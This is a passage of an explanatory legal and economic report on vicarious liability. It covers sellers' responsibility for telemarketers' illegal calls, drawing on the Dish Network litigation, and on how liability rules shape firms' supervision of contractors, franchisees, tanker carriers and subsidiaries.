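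Commissioner Ajit Pai, dissenting in part, thought that section 227(c) should cover any call by a telemarketer in the seller's authorized chain, whether or not the seller controlled the telemarketer. Pai argued that Congress had balanced this wider liability with a defense for sellers who took real precautions. The agency test could also defeat claims against telemarketers. If two telemarketers each call a consumer once for the same seller, and only one is the seller's agent, the consumer has not received two calls on behalf of the seller and cannot sue anyone.

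Pai also objected to the examples of apparent authority, because few people who answer a sales call know who approved the script or who has access to the seller's computers. His objection seems right under agency doctrine, since scripts and computer access are better evidence that the seller could control the telemarketer than of what the consumer believed.

### Hard cases

#### Faxes nobody ordered

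Jerry Clark ran a small hearing-aid business in Terre Haute, Indiana, and hired a marketing firm called B2B to advertise it by fax. The legal research site Midpage summarizes the resulting case, *Bridgeview Health Care Center v. Clark* (2016). Clark approved the advertisement and told B2B to send about 100 faxes within 20 miles of the city, but B2B sent 4,849 across three states. The trial court ordered Clark to pay $500 to each of 32 recipients inside the 20-mile radius, a total of $16,000, and nothing to anyone outside it. Under a benefit test, Clark could have owed $500 for every fax, or about $2.4 million.

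The Seventh Circuit affirmed, holding that agency rules decide whether a fax is sent "on behalf" of a business (the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces the passage). B2B had no express authority to send the distant faxes, because doing so contradicted Clark's instructions, and the court found no implied or apparent authority either. Since setting a limit was enough to protect Clark, the decision gives a business good reason to state its limits clearly, but much less reason to check whether its contractor keeps to them.

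In a later fax case, the plaintiff argued that Darden, the owner of the Olive Garden restaurants, was liable because the fax carried the Olive Garden trademark. Writing for the same appeals court, Judge Rovner rejected the argument because it would let a competitor bankrupt a company by sending thousands of faxes that promoted it, as Manatt's *Court Holds Olive Garden Not Liable for 'Never-Ending' Faxes* recounts. This is probably the best argument against a pure benefit test, because no amount of supervision would protect a company from such faxes.

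#### A contract that forbids robocalls

Royal Administration Services escaped liability for its telemarketers partly because it had too little control over how they worked. Its contract with the telemarketing firm, All American Auto Protection, also prohibited any act that broke state or federal law, including robocalling. Because the plaintiffs had no evidence that contradicted this ban, the Ninth Circuit held that the firm had no actual authority to make the unlawful calls.

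To decide whether Royal controlled the telemarketers as an employer would, the court used ten factors, including who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts, whether workers are paid by time or by the job, and whether the work is part of the principal's regular business. According to another Midpage summary, All American used its own office, phones and computers, paid its telemarketers by commission and sold for many companies. The telemarketers usually chose whose contract to offer only after the customer had become interested, so it is hard to say on whose behalf they began the call.

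Royal did supervise to some extent. Its president visited the call center about a dozen times between 2011 and 2014, and the call center's officials gave assurances that their staff dialed customers one at a time and complied with the Do-Not-Call list. The plaintiffs, Charles Jones and Josh Watson, were both on that list and each reported four calls in the spring of 2014. On appeal, nobody disputed that there was enough evidence of violations.

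All American expected to go bankrupt, so it dismissed its lawyers and stopped defending the case. That left Jones and Watson with a default against a failing firm and no claim against the seller, the outcome the FCC had wanted to prevent. The court called the firm's lack of money immaterial to actual authority. Apparent authority might have been a better argument, because the FCC had said that a contractual ban on unlawful calls would not by itself protect a seller if the telemarketer had apparent authority. Jones and Watson did not pursue that argument or ratification on appeal.

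#### Audits that found violations

United Student Aid Funds (USA Funds) owned billions of dollars in student loans. Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019) explains that USA Funds' loan servicer hired debt collectors, and that USA Funds had no direct contract with them. According to Delnero, a lawyer who wrote about the case, audits revealed alleged TCPA violations by the collectors, but USA Funds kept accepting the payments they brought in.

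In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the FCC's orders do not make a creditor automatically liable for its debt collectors, but that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified its collectors' conduct. According to Reed Smith's (2019) summary of the majority's reasoning, either actual knowledge of the violations or willful ignorance could support that finding. The majority also held that ratification can create an agency relationship where none existed before. Judge Bybee, dissenting, predicted that the decision would "send shudders through the industry" (quoted in Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders in Ninth Circuit*).

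The audits put USA Funds in the position that worried Arlen and Kraakman, but auditing less would also have been risky, because willful ignorance can support ratification too. Acting on what an audit finds is safer. USA Funds got into legal trouble because it kept taking the money the collectors brought in after it had audited them.

#### Chains of lead sellers

Many sellers never hire a caller and instead buy leads (the details of people who may want the product) from firms that bought them from other firms. In *Kristensen*, a case over text messages advertising loans, three lenders each had an agreement with LeadPile, a company that buys and sells leads. LeadPile had a contract with another firm, Click Media. Burr & Forman's *Ninth Circuit Finds No Vicarious Liability Under the TCPA* reports that neither the lenders nor two marketing companies were vicariously liable for the texts.

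Because ratification depends on knowledge, a long chain of contractors can protect a seller that would have been liable if it had hired the caller itself. The protection is weaker once the seller learns what the callers are doing, as USA Funds did, even if it has no contract with them.

In *Lucas v. Telemarketer Calling From (407) 476-5680* (2019), a man on the registry sued companies that had sold telephone numbers to telemarketers and let them choose the name that appeared on caller ID. The Sixth Circuit held that the suppliers were not vicariously liable because the telemarketers were not acting for them or under their control, the National Law Review reports. Suppliers can still be liable under the TSR without an agency relationship. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a person violates the rule by giving substantial assistance to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously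 avoiding knowing, that it is breaking certain telemarketing rules.

### How much authority the FCC ruling has now

Dish challenged only the two paragraphs of the FCC's ruling that contain the examples of apparent authority and the sentence about unexercised power to supervise. In *DISH Network, L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission and United States of America* (2014), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the petition because those paragraphs were guidance, not a final order. The FCC agreed that they did not bind courts and could only persuade them, so the broadest statements in the ruling have never had the force of law.

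The rest of the ruling had more weight because seven federal appeals courts, including the Fourth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits, had held that FCC orders on the TCPA bound trial courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). They relied on the Hobbs Act, under which direct challenges to such orders go to the appeals courts.

The Supreme Court rejected that view in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* on June 20, 2025. McKesson had sent unsolicited faxes to medical practices, and the lower court had considered itself bound by an FCC order that excluded online fax services from the TCPA, as Midpage explains. The justices held, six to three, that trial courts must interpret the statute for themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

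The agency test is still in use, because several appeals courts have adopted agency law in their own decisions, which the trial courts beneath them must follow. The decision that cleared Allstate in June 2026, a year after *McLaughlin*, depended on whether each firm in the chain had authority to appoint the next.

But where no appeals court has settled the question, a trial judge is freer to accept Pai's reading of section 227(c), or even the states' reading. The FCC conceded in 2013 that the phrase "on behalf of", read on its own, might cover more than agency law does. It declined to adopt a broader reading mainly because its existing rules used the phrase more narrowly, and changing them would have required a formal rulemaking. Neither reason would stop a court from deciding that Congress meant something broader.

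## What telemarketing liability did to supervision: the Dish Network record and national data

Dish Network's hired callers broke the do-not-call rules for years while courts and the FCC were deciding whether sellers were liable for such calls. Two lawsuits later made Dish's contracts, audits and internal emails public. These documents show how one large company supervised its callers when its liability was uncertain, when regulators began to investigate, and after it promised in writing to do better.

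### Paying for new customers

Most of the evidence comes from the suit that the federal government and four states filed in Illinois in 2009. Judge Myerscough's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017) describes how Dish tried to catch up with its rival DirecTV by recruiting marketing firms, which it called order-entry retailers. These firms found customers and typed the orders into Dish's computer system, but held no stock and sold nothing of their own. Dish ran the credit check, installed the equipment and billed the customer. SSN, the firm that called Thomas Krakauer, was an order-entry retailer.

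Dish paid these firms a commission for each new customer and could take it back if the customer canceled within 180 days. Dish's own retail sales staff, up to the vice president in charge, also earned more when the retailers signed up more customers. Retailers of all kinds brought in 60% of Dish's new customers between 2004 and 2010. Most of those customers came through the order-entry firms, which never numbered more than about 80.

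Dish chose these firms for their sales volume and did no background checks. The head of the first firm was a convicted felon under a court order, obtained by the FTC, not to engage in deceptive practices. The Dish executive who recruited the firm never found out.

The contracts let Dish inspect a retailer's records on two days' notice and change its rules at any time. Dish used these powers mainly to protect itself. Some retailers cheated it by opening second accounts for existing customers, and others signed up people who soon canceled, which left Dish with the cost of the equipment and installation. Dish put far more effort into these problems than into illegal calls.

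| Activity | Fraud, misleading pitches and cancellations | Do-not-call violations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | In 2009 Dish cut its order-entry retailers from 76 to 32, dropping firms for fraud and high cancellation rates | It made SSN an order-entry retailer in 2004, knowing that SSN used recorded calls |
| Setting limits | It rewrote sales scripts and required set disclosures | It told retailers to obey the law, and from October 2008 to check their lists against the registry |
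| Watching | It audited retailers for fraud and scored sales calls on 45 criteria | It traced some complaints but did not inspect call records or calling lists |
| Correcting or stopping | It dropped 40 retailers between October 2008 and March 2009 | It mostly gave warnings, with a few fines and terminations |

In late 2008 a former employee of the retailer American Satellite told one of Dish's internal auditors that the retailer was defrauding Dish. The former employee also said it was making a huge number of calls to people on the registry, but the auditor was interested only in the fraud.

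This contrast is good evidence for the incentive argument, because it involves the same company and the same retailers. Dish supervised closely for fraud and cancellations, which lost it money, but hardly looked for illegal calls, which were a nuisance to strangers. Its supervision also worked when it tried. After the cuts of 2009, new customers rose from 71,000 to 100,000 a month and cancellation rates fell. But the difference in effort may partly reflect how easy each problem was to see, since cancellations showed up in Dish's own accounts and it had to go looking for illegal calls. Retailers could also deceive Dish, as American Satellite did by sending in fake recordings of sales calls to be scored.

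### Early warnings

Dish's managers knew early on that some retailers were calling illegally. In March 2002 a regional sales director wrote that SSN's recorded calls had caused some concern, but that this seemed "greatly outweighed by the results". In June 2004 SSN happened to call Charlie Ergen, Dish's chief executive, with a recorded pitch for DirecTV. Ergen asked why Dish couldn't copy the technique. By September SSN was signing up about 9,000 customers a month for DirecTV and only 350 for Dish, so Dish raised its commission to win more of them.

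In September 2005, one of Dish's lawyers warned in an email that SSN was a problem "because we know what he is doing" ("he" was SSN's owner). Dish had so far "successfully resisted the argument" that it was responsible for independent retailers, the lawyer wrote. The lawyer suggested putting SSN on probation and terminating it after any further violation. A month later Dish learned of more recorded calls by SSN, and Dish's only response was to have a manager tell the owner to stop.

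The email shows that fear of liability led someone at Dish to recommend discipline. But the lawyer was worried because Dish knew about the calls, and a company that reasons this way may choose not to know. Arlen and Kraakman's concern about monitoring rests on the same logic.

Complaints rose sharply in 2006, and that August Dish set up a compliance department. The department used sting operations to identify callers who hid their names. If the caller called a complaining consumer again, the consumer placed an order with a credit card supplied by Dish, and the order showed which retailer had made the call. In the last four months of 2006 the stings caught a retailer named JSR five to seven times. But the compliance staff could only recommend discipline, and senior sales executives had to approve it. In December one of those executives advised keeping JSR, which was bringing in 1,500 to 2,000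 customers a month.

Dish ended JSR's contract in February 2007, after learning that a Missouri court had issued a restraining order against the firm. JSR kept selling through another retailer until March. It made 3.3 million calls to registered numbers in the first three months of that year.

Legal pressure on a caller also ended the largest set of illegal calls in the case. Over about four months in 2005, a contractor made 43 million recorded calls for the retailer Star Satellite. A congressman complained in October, and a Dish executive shouted at Star Satellite's owner and threatened to shut the business down. The calls continued until late November, when Star Satellite stopped using the contractor because the FTC had demanded the contractor's calling records. This suggests that enforcement can stop illegal calls, but here the effective pressure was on the caller, not the seller.

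### The promise of 2009

By 2008 the FTC and a group of states were investigating Dish, and the company tightened its rules. That October it required its marketers to check their calling lists through a contractor called PossibleNow and to keep proof. In July 2009 it settled with 46 state attorneys general. Dish paid nearly $6 million and promised to investigate do-not-call complaints, monitor whether its marketers complied, and discipline those that did not.

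Judge Catherine Eagles, who tried Krakauer's case, compared this promise with what Dish did about SSN. When Krakauer complained in May 2009, SSN admitted using an old customer list that it had not run through PossibleNow. Dish understood that nobody had checked the list since 2003. It told SSN not to call Krakauer again but did not tell it to stop using the list. A year later, after the settlement, Richard Campbell made almost the same complaint and SSN gave almost the same explanation. Dish told SSN to be cautious and to take Campbell off its list. Between May 2010 and August 2011, SSN made 51,119 calls to people on the registry, including five to Krakauer.

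Dish's compliance manager testified that finding out whether a retailer had broken the law was "not my job". The department never looked at SSN's call records. Dish's co-founder testified that the company had already been doing what the settlement required, but Eagles called that testimony patently inaccurate.

Several employees said it was not feasible to monitor the marketers. Eagles did not believe them, partly because PossibleNow had offered in 2009 to audit Dish's marketers for $1,000 to $4,500 each. Dish bought no audits. Auditing all 32 order-entry retailers it still had at the end of that year would have cost at most $144,000. A $4,500 audit of SSN would have been worth buying if it cut the chance of a $61 million judgment by as little as one in 13,000.

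Dish could not have known in 2009 that it would face such a judgment. The law was unsettled, and in Philip Charvat's suit over similar calls a trial court accepted Dish's argument that it was not responsible for its retailers. But legal uncertainty only partly explains why Dish kept SSN. SSN accounted for less than a tenth of a percent of Dish's budget for new customers in 2011, so Dish had little to lose by dropping it. A company that weighed costs as the incentive argument assumes would probably have dropped SSN once 46 attorneys general were involved. Neglect seems more likely than a calculated gamble, especially in a company whose sales executives could overrule its compliance staff.

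Dish also made mistakes in its own calling, for which it was plainly liable. Myerscough found that Dish and the telemarketing vendors in its direct sales operation had made about 4.3 million illegal calls, many of them because Dish misapplied the rule that lets a company call its recent customers. But Dish had set up a system to check many of its own calling lists against the registry, and it did less to check SSN's.

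Dish finally dropped SSN in 2013, the same year the FCC issued its ruling on sellers' liability. The timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

### What the courts decided

After the jury in Krakauer's case found against Dish in January 2017, Eagles had to decide whether the violations were willful or knowing, which would allow triple damages. She found that they were, for two reasons. First, SSN knew what it was doing, and a principal is responsible for an agent's willful acts within the agent's authority. Second, Dish's own conduct was enough by itself, because Dish knew SSN's history and made no effort to check on it. Eagles concluded that Dish "cared about stopping complaints, not about achieving TCPA compliance".

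Eagles tripled the jury's award to $1,200 a call. She reasoned that Dish's payment of nearly $6 million in 2009 had not changed its procedures, so deterring the company would take about ten times as much. Wilkinson upheld the resulting $61 million judgment in 2019.

The Illinois case involved far more calls. In June 2017 Myerscough found more than 66 million violations of the TSR and ordered Dish to pay $280 million for these and for violations of the TCPA and state laws. On appeal, in *United States of America v. Dish Network L.L.C*, Judge Easterbrook (2020) upheld nearly all of the findings on liability but objected to Myerscough's broad reading of "cause" in the TSR. He reasoned that hiring a contractor causes calls but does not necessarily cause illegal ones. Some retailers would also break the speed limit, he added, and nobody would say that Dish had caused that. He also doubted Dish's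 test, which would have excluded remote effects. The court did not decide what "cause" means, because the retailers were Dish's agents and that made Dish liable for their calls.

Dish's contract stated that the retailers were not its agents. Easterbrook held that this made no difference, because the same contract gave Dish complete control by letting it change the retailers' rules at any time. The contract also required retailers to obey the law, and Dish compared itself to Jerry Clark, the hearing-aid seller who was not liable for faxes sent outside his area. Easterbrook answered that the local faxes were just as illegal, and that Clark was liable for those because he had authorized them. Dish had authorized its retailers to sell by phone across the country, and it knew they were breaking the law when they did.

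If sellers could avoid liability just by adding a clause telling contractors to obey the law, they would have little reason to do anything more. The decision also makes ignorance less useful to a seller once a court has found an agency relationship. Under the FTC Act, a company owes a penalty only if it knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule, and Dish argued that it did not know about each call. Easterbrook replied that the law treats a principal as knowing what its agents know. Records from monitoring could still help a claimant prove the case, however.

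Easterbrook sent the penalty back for recalculation because Myerscough had based it on Dish's ability to pay, setting it at 20% of a year's profits. He wrote that a court should start from the harm and multiply it to account for the many violations that nobody catches. Arlen and Kraakman's formula, which divides the harm by the probability of detection, follows the same principle.

### The settlement and the supervision order

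The parties settled the amount in December 2020. Dish agreed to pay $126 million to the federal government and $84 million to the four states, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*. That is about $3 for each of the 66 million violations, compared with $1,200 a call in Krakauer's case.

The callers paid far less. Star Satellite agreed to a penalty of about $4.4 million, but the government suspended all but $75,000, which is less than a fifth of a cent for each of its 43 million calls. Regulators usually suspend a penalty like this when the defendant cannot pay, and the FCC had given callers' lack of money as a reason for holding sellers liable.

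Myerscough had also issued an order in 2017 on how Dish must supervise its marketing. LexBlog's *Dish Network Hit with Record $280 Million Civil Penalty* (2017) reports that Dish had to hire a telemarketing-compliance expert to write procedures for itself and its main retailers. Willkie's *FTC issues largest fine yet for TSR, TCPA violations* (2020) explains that Dish also had to keep extensive records to demonstrate its compliance and send compliance materials to the Justice Department and the FTC twice a year until 2027.

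The order even covers calls that consumers make to Dish. According to a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois' *United States of America et al v. Dish Network LLC*, one reason is that many retailers had used recorded messages that asked people to press 1 to speak to a salesperson, which disguised that the retailer had placed the call. The same court's *Stipulated Order for Monetary Judgment* left all of these duties in place after the settlement.

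No published figures seem to show whether the order reduced illegal calls. If they did fall, the cause might be fewer callers rather than better supervision, since Dish had only 17 order-entry retailers left by October 2016 and about half of those made sales calls. One also could not credit the threat of damages for supervision that a judge had ordered. Dish's conduct fits the incentive argument fairly well, since the company did little while its liability was uncertain and tightened its rules when investigators arrived. But neither the new rules nor a multimillion-dollar settlement led it to check what SSN was doing.

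### Complaints and lawsuits across the country

Three people told the FCC that lawsuits had stopped illegal calls, but this is weak evidence because they gave no figures, and people whose lawsuits failed to stop the calls may not have written in. Dish's practices also suggest that a seller might stop calling only the people who made trouble for it. From 2007, Dish circulated a list of consumers with unresolved complaints and told its retailers never to call them for any reason.

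National figures cover many more people but are hard to interpret. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell 58%, from 5.01 million in fiscal 2021 to 2.09 million in 2024, and then rose to 2.62 million in 2025. By one industry count, TCPA lawsuits rose 60% in 2025, to 2,628, and repeat plaintiffs brought more than half of them.

Seller liability probably does not explain the drop in complaints, because courts applied much the same agency test in 2024 as in 2021. Over the same period, however, phone companies blocked more suspicious calls, and from mid-2021 large carriers had to use a system that checks whether a caller is entitled to use the number on the caller ID. Both measures could reduce complaints without any seller supervising its callers. Many of the remaining calls come from fraudsters, often abroad, whom a lawsuit against a seller would not reach.

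The rise in 2025 is no easier to explain. Even if lawsuits deter illegal calls over time, the two can rise together, because more illegal calls also give people more reasons to sue.

Complaints are also a poor measure of how many illegal calls people receive. Dish traced only two complaints about registered numbers to SSN in the year before SSN began its 51,119 calls and the first few days of calling. Eagles noted that most people who get such calls do not complain, and that Dish could not trace most of the complaints it received. Dish's compliance manager nonetheless assumed that a year without complaints about SSN meant SSN was obeying the law. Counting lawsuits has a similar weakness, because Krakauer's case was one suit but covered 18,066 people.

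No study appears to have used a comparison group to separate the effect of seller liability from other causes. Such a study might compare similar sellers in parts of the country where courts applied different tests for liability, and count calls directly with phone lines set up to record incoming calls.

### The dispute over private lawsuits

Business groups argue that plaintiffs use the TCPA to sue solvent companies that are easy to find, while the worst callers hide or have no money. They also suspect that some people sue for a living, given the large share of repeat plaintiffs. Dish's compliance staff shared this suspicion and called such people "harvesters" and "frequent flyers", but they knew that some of these people's complaints were about real violations.

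Suing the solvent company makes sense if the worst callers are working for it, as Star Satellite was for Dish. The business groups have a better case about outright fraud, because there is no genuine seller to supervise the caller. The potential effect of seller liability depends on what share of illegal calls come from people working for real companies that can pay. Neither the complaint totals nor the lawsuit counts measure that share.

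Consumer groups reply that the private right to sue is what deters sellers. Wilkinson writes that few people would sue over a nuisance call, so Congress set damages that do not depend on proof of loss and made it practical for many people to sue together. Public enforcement against Dish was slow. The federal case took more than eleven years from filing to settlement, and Dish broke its promise to the attorneys general.

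But private enforcement also came too late to make Dish supervise SSN. Krakauer sued in 2014, three years after the calls covered by his case and a year after Dish had dropped SSN. His suit won money for the people SSN had called. If it deterred anyone, it did so by changing how Dish treated its remaining retailers or by frightening other sellers who heard about the judgment, and nobody seems to have measured either effect.

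## When control creates the liability: contractors, franchises and separate companies

Dish was liable for its retailers partly because it had kept the power to change their rules whenever it liked. Another company might keep less power, because if liability depends on the right to control, a business that gives up the power to direct a contractor's work usually also escapes liability for the contractor's wrongs. A rule meant to encourage supervision can therefore make it more expensive to supervise contractors than to leave them alone.

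### How supervision can cost more than distance

In the earlier example of the chemical company and its waste hauler, the hauler has $200,000 in assets, a dumping does $1,000,000 of damage, and spending $20,000 a year on trackers and checks cuts the chance of a dumping from 5% to 2%. Suppose a court would treat these checks, and the instructions that go with them, as enough control to make the hauler the company's employee. If the company avoids this control, the hauler is an independent contractor and only the hauler is liable. The hauler will raise its fee to cover the damages it expects to pay, so it makes sense to count the two firms' costs together.

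| Each year | The company keeps its distance | The company supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supervision | $0 | $20,000 |
| Damages the two firms expect to pay | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost to the two firms | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected damage that neither firm pays for | $40,000 | $0 |

The company saves $30,000 by not supervising, and the expected damage to the river rises from $20,000 to $50,000 a year. If the law made the company liable either way, the two firms' combined costs would be $50,000 without supervision and $40,000 with it, so the company would supervise.

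Keeping the hauler at a distance saves the company money only because the hauler cannot pay damages in full. If it could, its fee would include the whole $50,000, and the company would pay for the checks under either rule.

Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, criticize vicarious liability on these grounds. They argue that organizations do not use every cost-effective means of making contractors careful, because careful contractors do not maximize the organizations' profits. The chemical company, for example, could insist that its hauler carry insurance, or refuse to renew the contract of a hauler with a bad record. Both would raise its hauling costs, and the benefit would go to the river's users.

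Arlen and MacLeod add that the rule encourages organizations to hire contractors who cannot pay damages, which undermines the contractors' own liability. So the contractor and the organization can both stop taking care. An organization will prefer a contractor when the damages it avoids are worth more to it than the control it gives up. Little care is lost if the contractor knows the job better than the organization does, but much more is lost if the organization could have prevented accidents cheaply.

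A firm's incentive to supervise also depends on whether liability comes from having the right to control the work or from using it. If having the right is enough, a firm that has it gains nothing by leaving it unused and can avoid liability only by removing it from the contract. If only exercised control counts, the firm can keep the right, but each instruction it gives adds to its risk of liability. In practice the two tests overlap, because courts treat the instructions a firm has given as evidence that it had the right to give them.

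### Manuals, franchises and platforms

In *Jackson v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1972), a court treated a company's safety work as evidence against it. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) explains that the plaintiff had enough evidence of Standard Oil's control over its contractors' training for the company to be liable for their negligence. Much of that evidence consisted of operating safety manuals that Standard Oil had given the contractor. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise oil companies to stop handing out manuals. Other courts give companies more room to supervise. The Ninth Circuit found Royal Administration Services not liable even though the company had approved its telemarketers' scripts.

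Research on the petrochemical industry suggests that some firms do give up supervision. Brooks cites a 1995 study by James Rebitzer, which found that employers' liability had encouraged major firms to contract out the safety training and supervision of some workers, even though they were often better placed to do it themselves. This is closer to the paradox than evidence that firms use more contractors, because these firms handed over the supervision itself. A literature review from the Upjohn Institute lists uncertainty over who should train contract workers among the main topics in research on their safety.

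A franchisor licenses its brand and methods to independent owners, who run the outlets and employ the staff. It has to keep some control, because customers expect the same product everywhere and a trademark owner that ignores quality can lose the trademark. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a franchisee's employee sued Domino's over alleged sexual harassment by a supervisor. The California Supreme Court held, four to three, that Domino's was not vicariously liable, because the franchisee was in charge of the day-to-day hiring, supervision and discipline of its workers. The court distinguished control over the product from control over the staff, so Domino's can safely dictate how franchisees make pizza but risks liability if it starts disciplining their managers.

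Labor law has a similar problem with joint employers, which are companies that share enough control over another firm's workers to have an employer's duties toward them, such as bargaining with their union. In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board decided that control a company had reserved but never used could count toward making it a joint employer. In 2020 the Board issued a rule that required substantial direct and immediate control. A franchisor worried about the 2015 test would remove powers from its contracts, while under the 2020 rule it could keep those powers as long as it rarely used them. The second response is worse for supervision because the franchisor could step in but has a legal reason not to.

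Delivery and ride-hailing companies also have reason to avoid looking like employers. Cunningham-Parmeter objects in *When Amazon Drivers Kill* that Amazon and Uber deny responsibility for crashes by classifying their drivers as independent contractors. According to Cunningham-Parmeter, American firms have long used that label to avoid liability, and courts made the rules flexible enough to deal with it.

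A company that relabels its drivers as contractors but keeps directing them may supervise them as closely as before. The remedy then is for courts to disregard the label. The paradox arises only if the company trains or directs its drivers less. Even then, liability for crashes may not be the reason, because using contractors also saves the company payroll taxes and the cost of employee benefits.

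### How firms reorganized when liability changed

The best-known estimate of how far firms go to avoid liability comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The delay helps a large company avoid paying, because it can give the dangerous work to a small firm that may have closed by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins examined how changes in liability rules in the early 1970s affected the entry of small corporations into risky industries, and concluded that attempts to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%.

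That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause. Small firms enter an industry for many reasons, and counting them does not show who hired them or how closely anyone supervised their work. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of pollution laws that differed between states and changed over time, gives some reason for doubt. After accounting for the possibility that a state's pollution influences which laws it adopts, the study found that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

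#### Oil companies and their tankers

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the limits on liability for spills and let states impose unlimited liability, as many did. Industry observers predicted that the large oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old tankers and few assets.

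Brooks uses a numerical model to show why they might not. A firm can do a risky job itself or pay a supplier with assets of 500 to do it. An accident would cause damage of 1,000, and extra precautions costing 8 would reduce its probability from 2% to 1%. The firm cannot see whether the supplier takes them. If the firm can never be liable for the supplier, the two expect a joint profit of 86 when a careless supplier does the job, compared with 79 when the firm does it carefully.

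If the firm may have to pay whatever the supplier cannot, contracting out is still the better choice when the chance of having to pay is below 70%, or below about 57% if the damage doubles to 2,000. The firm gains less from hiring the supplier because it ends up paying for some of the supplier's carelessness.

The tanker data fit this account better than the industry's prediction. About 20 of the largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. In the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed in this way, the major companies' domestic shipments rose by only 12% in 1990 and had fallen back by 1991.

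Supervision seems to have increased too. Brooks reports that the oil companies that kept hiring independent carriers set up elaborate and costly systems to monitor and inspect their ships. Spills from tankers and barges fell from an average of about 3.7 million gallons a year in 1982–1988 to about 0.8 million a year in 1991–1996. But the Act also required ships to have double hulls by 2010, and companies were moving less domestic crude by water, so the drop was not due to liability alone.

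The speed of the change is a little suspicious. The Act became law only in August 1990, and the large companies' share of US tanker capacity stayed at around 30% until 1992. They could have carried more oil on chartered ships, but part of the jump might reflect a change in who was recorded as the operator. Brooks also points out that damages and the chance of being held liable for a carrier both rose after the spill, and that the data cannot separate their effects.

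Some companies did try to limit their exposure. Many moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unfamiliar names, and others sold their tankers. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary SeaRiver but denied that the new name was an attempt to avoid liability.

#### Parent companies and polluting plants

A company's owners do not normally have to pay its debts, so a subsidiary protects its parent from liability. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) tested whether stronger protection makes subsidiaries pollute more. Under the US Superfund law, the owner or operator of a toxic site can be made to pay for cleaning it up. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts treated a parent as an operator if it was able to control its subsidiary, while others did so only if it had actually exercised control. The rest generally held a parent liable only if it had abused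 the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

The Supreme Court rejected both control tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Apart from cases of abuse, a parent company is now liable only if it helps run the polluting facility in a way that goes beyond normal oversight. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the decision gave parents more protection with plants in regions where courts already applied the narrow rule. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and they compared plants with the same parent or plants that used the same chemicals.

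In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution. Production and employment did not change measurably, so the plants probably polluted more because they took less care. The effect was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most.

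*Bestfoods* also made supervision safer for parents, which can now monitor a subsidiary's performance, approve its budgets and set general policies without becoming liable for a cleanup. Yet pollution rose, presumably because parents now had less to lose from a cleanup the subsidiary could not afford. It should have fallen if fear of liability had been the main obstacle to supervision. The study did not measure oversight directly, but it suggests that letting firms supervise without risking liability does little if they no longer pay for the harm.

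| Study | Liability that changed | Main result | Does it measure vicarious liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Damages for diseases that appear years after exposure | About 20% more small corporations | No. It measures how firms divided up dangerous work |
| Brooks | Damages for oil spills, and the chance of answering for a carrier | Large companies' share of shipments rose from 28.8% to 62.2% in a year | Only in part, because both changed together |
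| Akey and Appel | Parents' liability for their subsidiaries' cleanup costs | Ground pollution rose 5% to 9% | Not for contractors, but it measures something close: liability for a separate company that the parent owns |

The oil companies and the parent companies had sensible reasons to move in opposite directions. An oil company that hired a weak carrier still risked paying for the carrier's spills, while *Bestfoods* made it more likely that a parent could leave a cleanup bill with its subsidiary. Neither study isolates the case in the hauler example, where a firm becomes liable for an independent contractor because it supervised that contractor.

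### Liability that does not depend on control

Outsourcing does not fully protect a firm from liability. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that the common account of firms avoiding liability by outsourcing is incomplete. Several of the other grounds for liability do not require a firm to direct anyone's work, though each has gaps.

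Ratification depends largely on what the firm knows, and a firm at a distance may never learn what its contractor has done. Apparent authority does not help a cyclist hit by a contractor's van, or people who live beside a polluted river, because they did not rely on anyone's appearance of authority.

A firm keeps some duties no matter who does the work, and many courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities. The rule fits the economic argument well because it gives a firm no reason to avoid control. But courts apply it narrowly. According to Brooks, they have generally refused to treat transporting petroleum as dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

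Courts can also hold a firm liable for choosing an incompetent contractor. In 1977 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that a contractor with too little money could count as incompetent. A company would then have been liable for choosing a judgment-proof hauler, which would have removed most of the advantage of hiring one. The court abandoned the idea in 1993.

#### The freight broker's choice of carrier

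Freight brokers find trucking companies (carriers) to move other people's goods, but they don't own the trucks or employ the drivers. Nearly 28,000 brokers arrange about a third of the freight shipped in the United States, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026). A broker keeps the difference between what the seller of the goods pays and what the carrier charges, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) explains. The broker therefore earns more when the carrier charges less.

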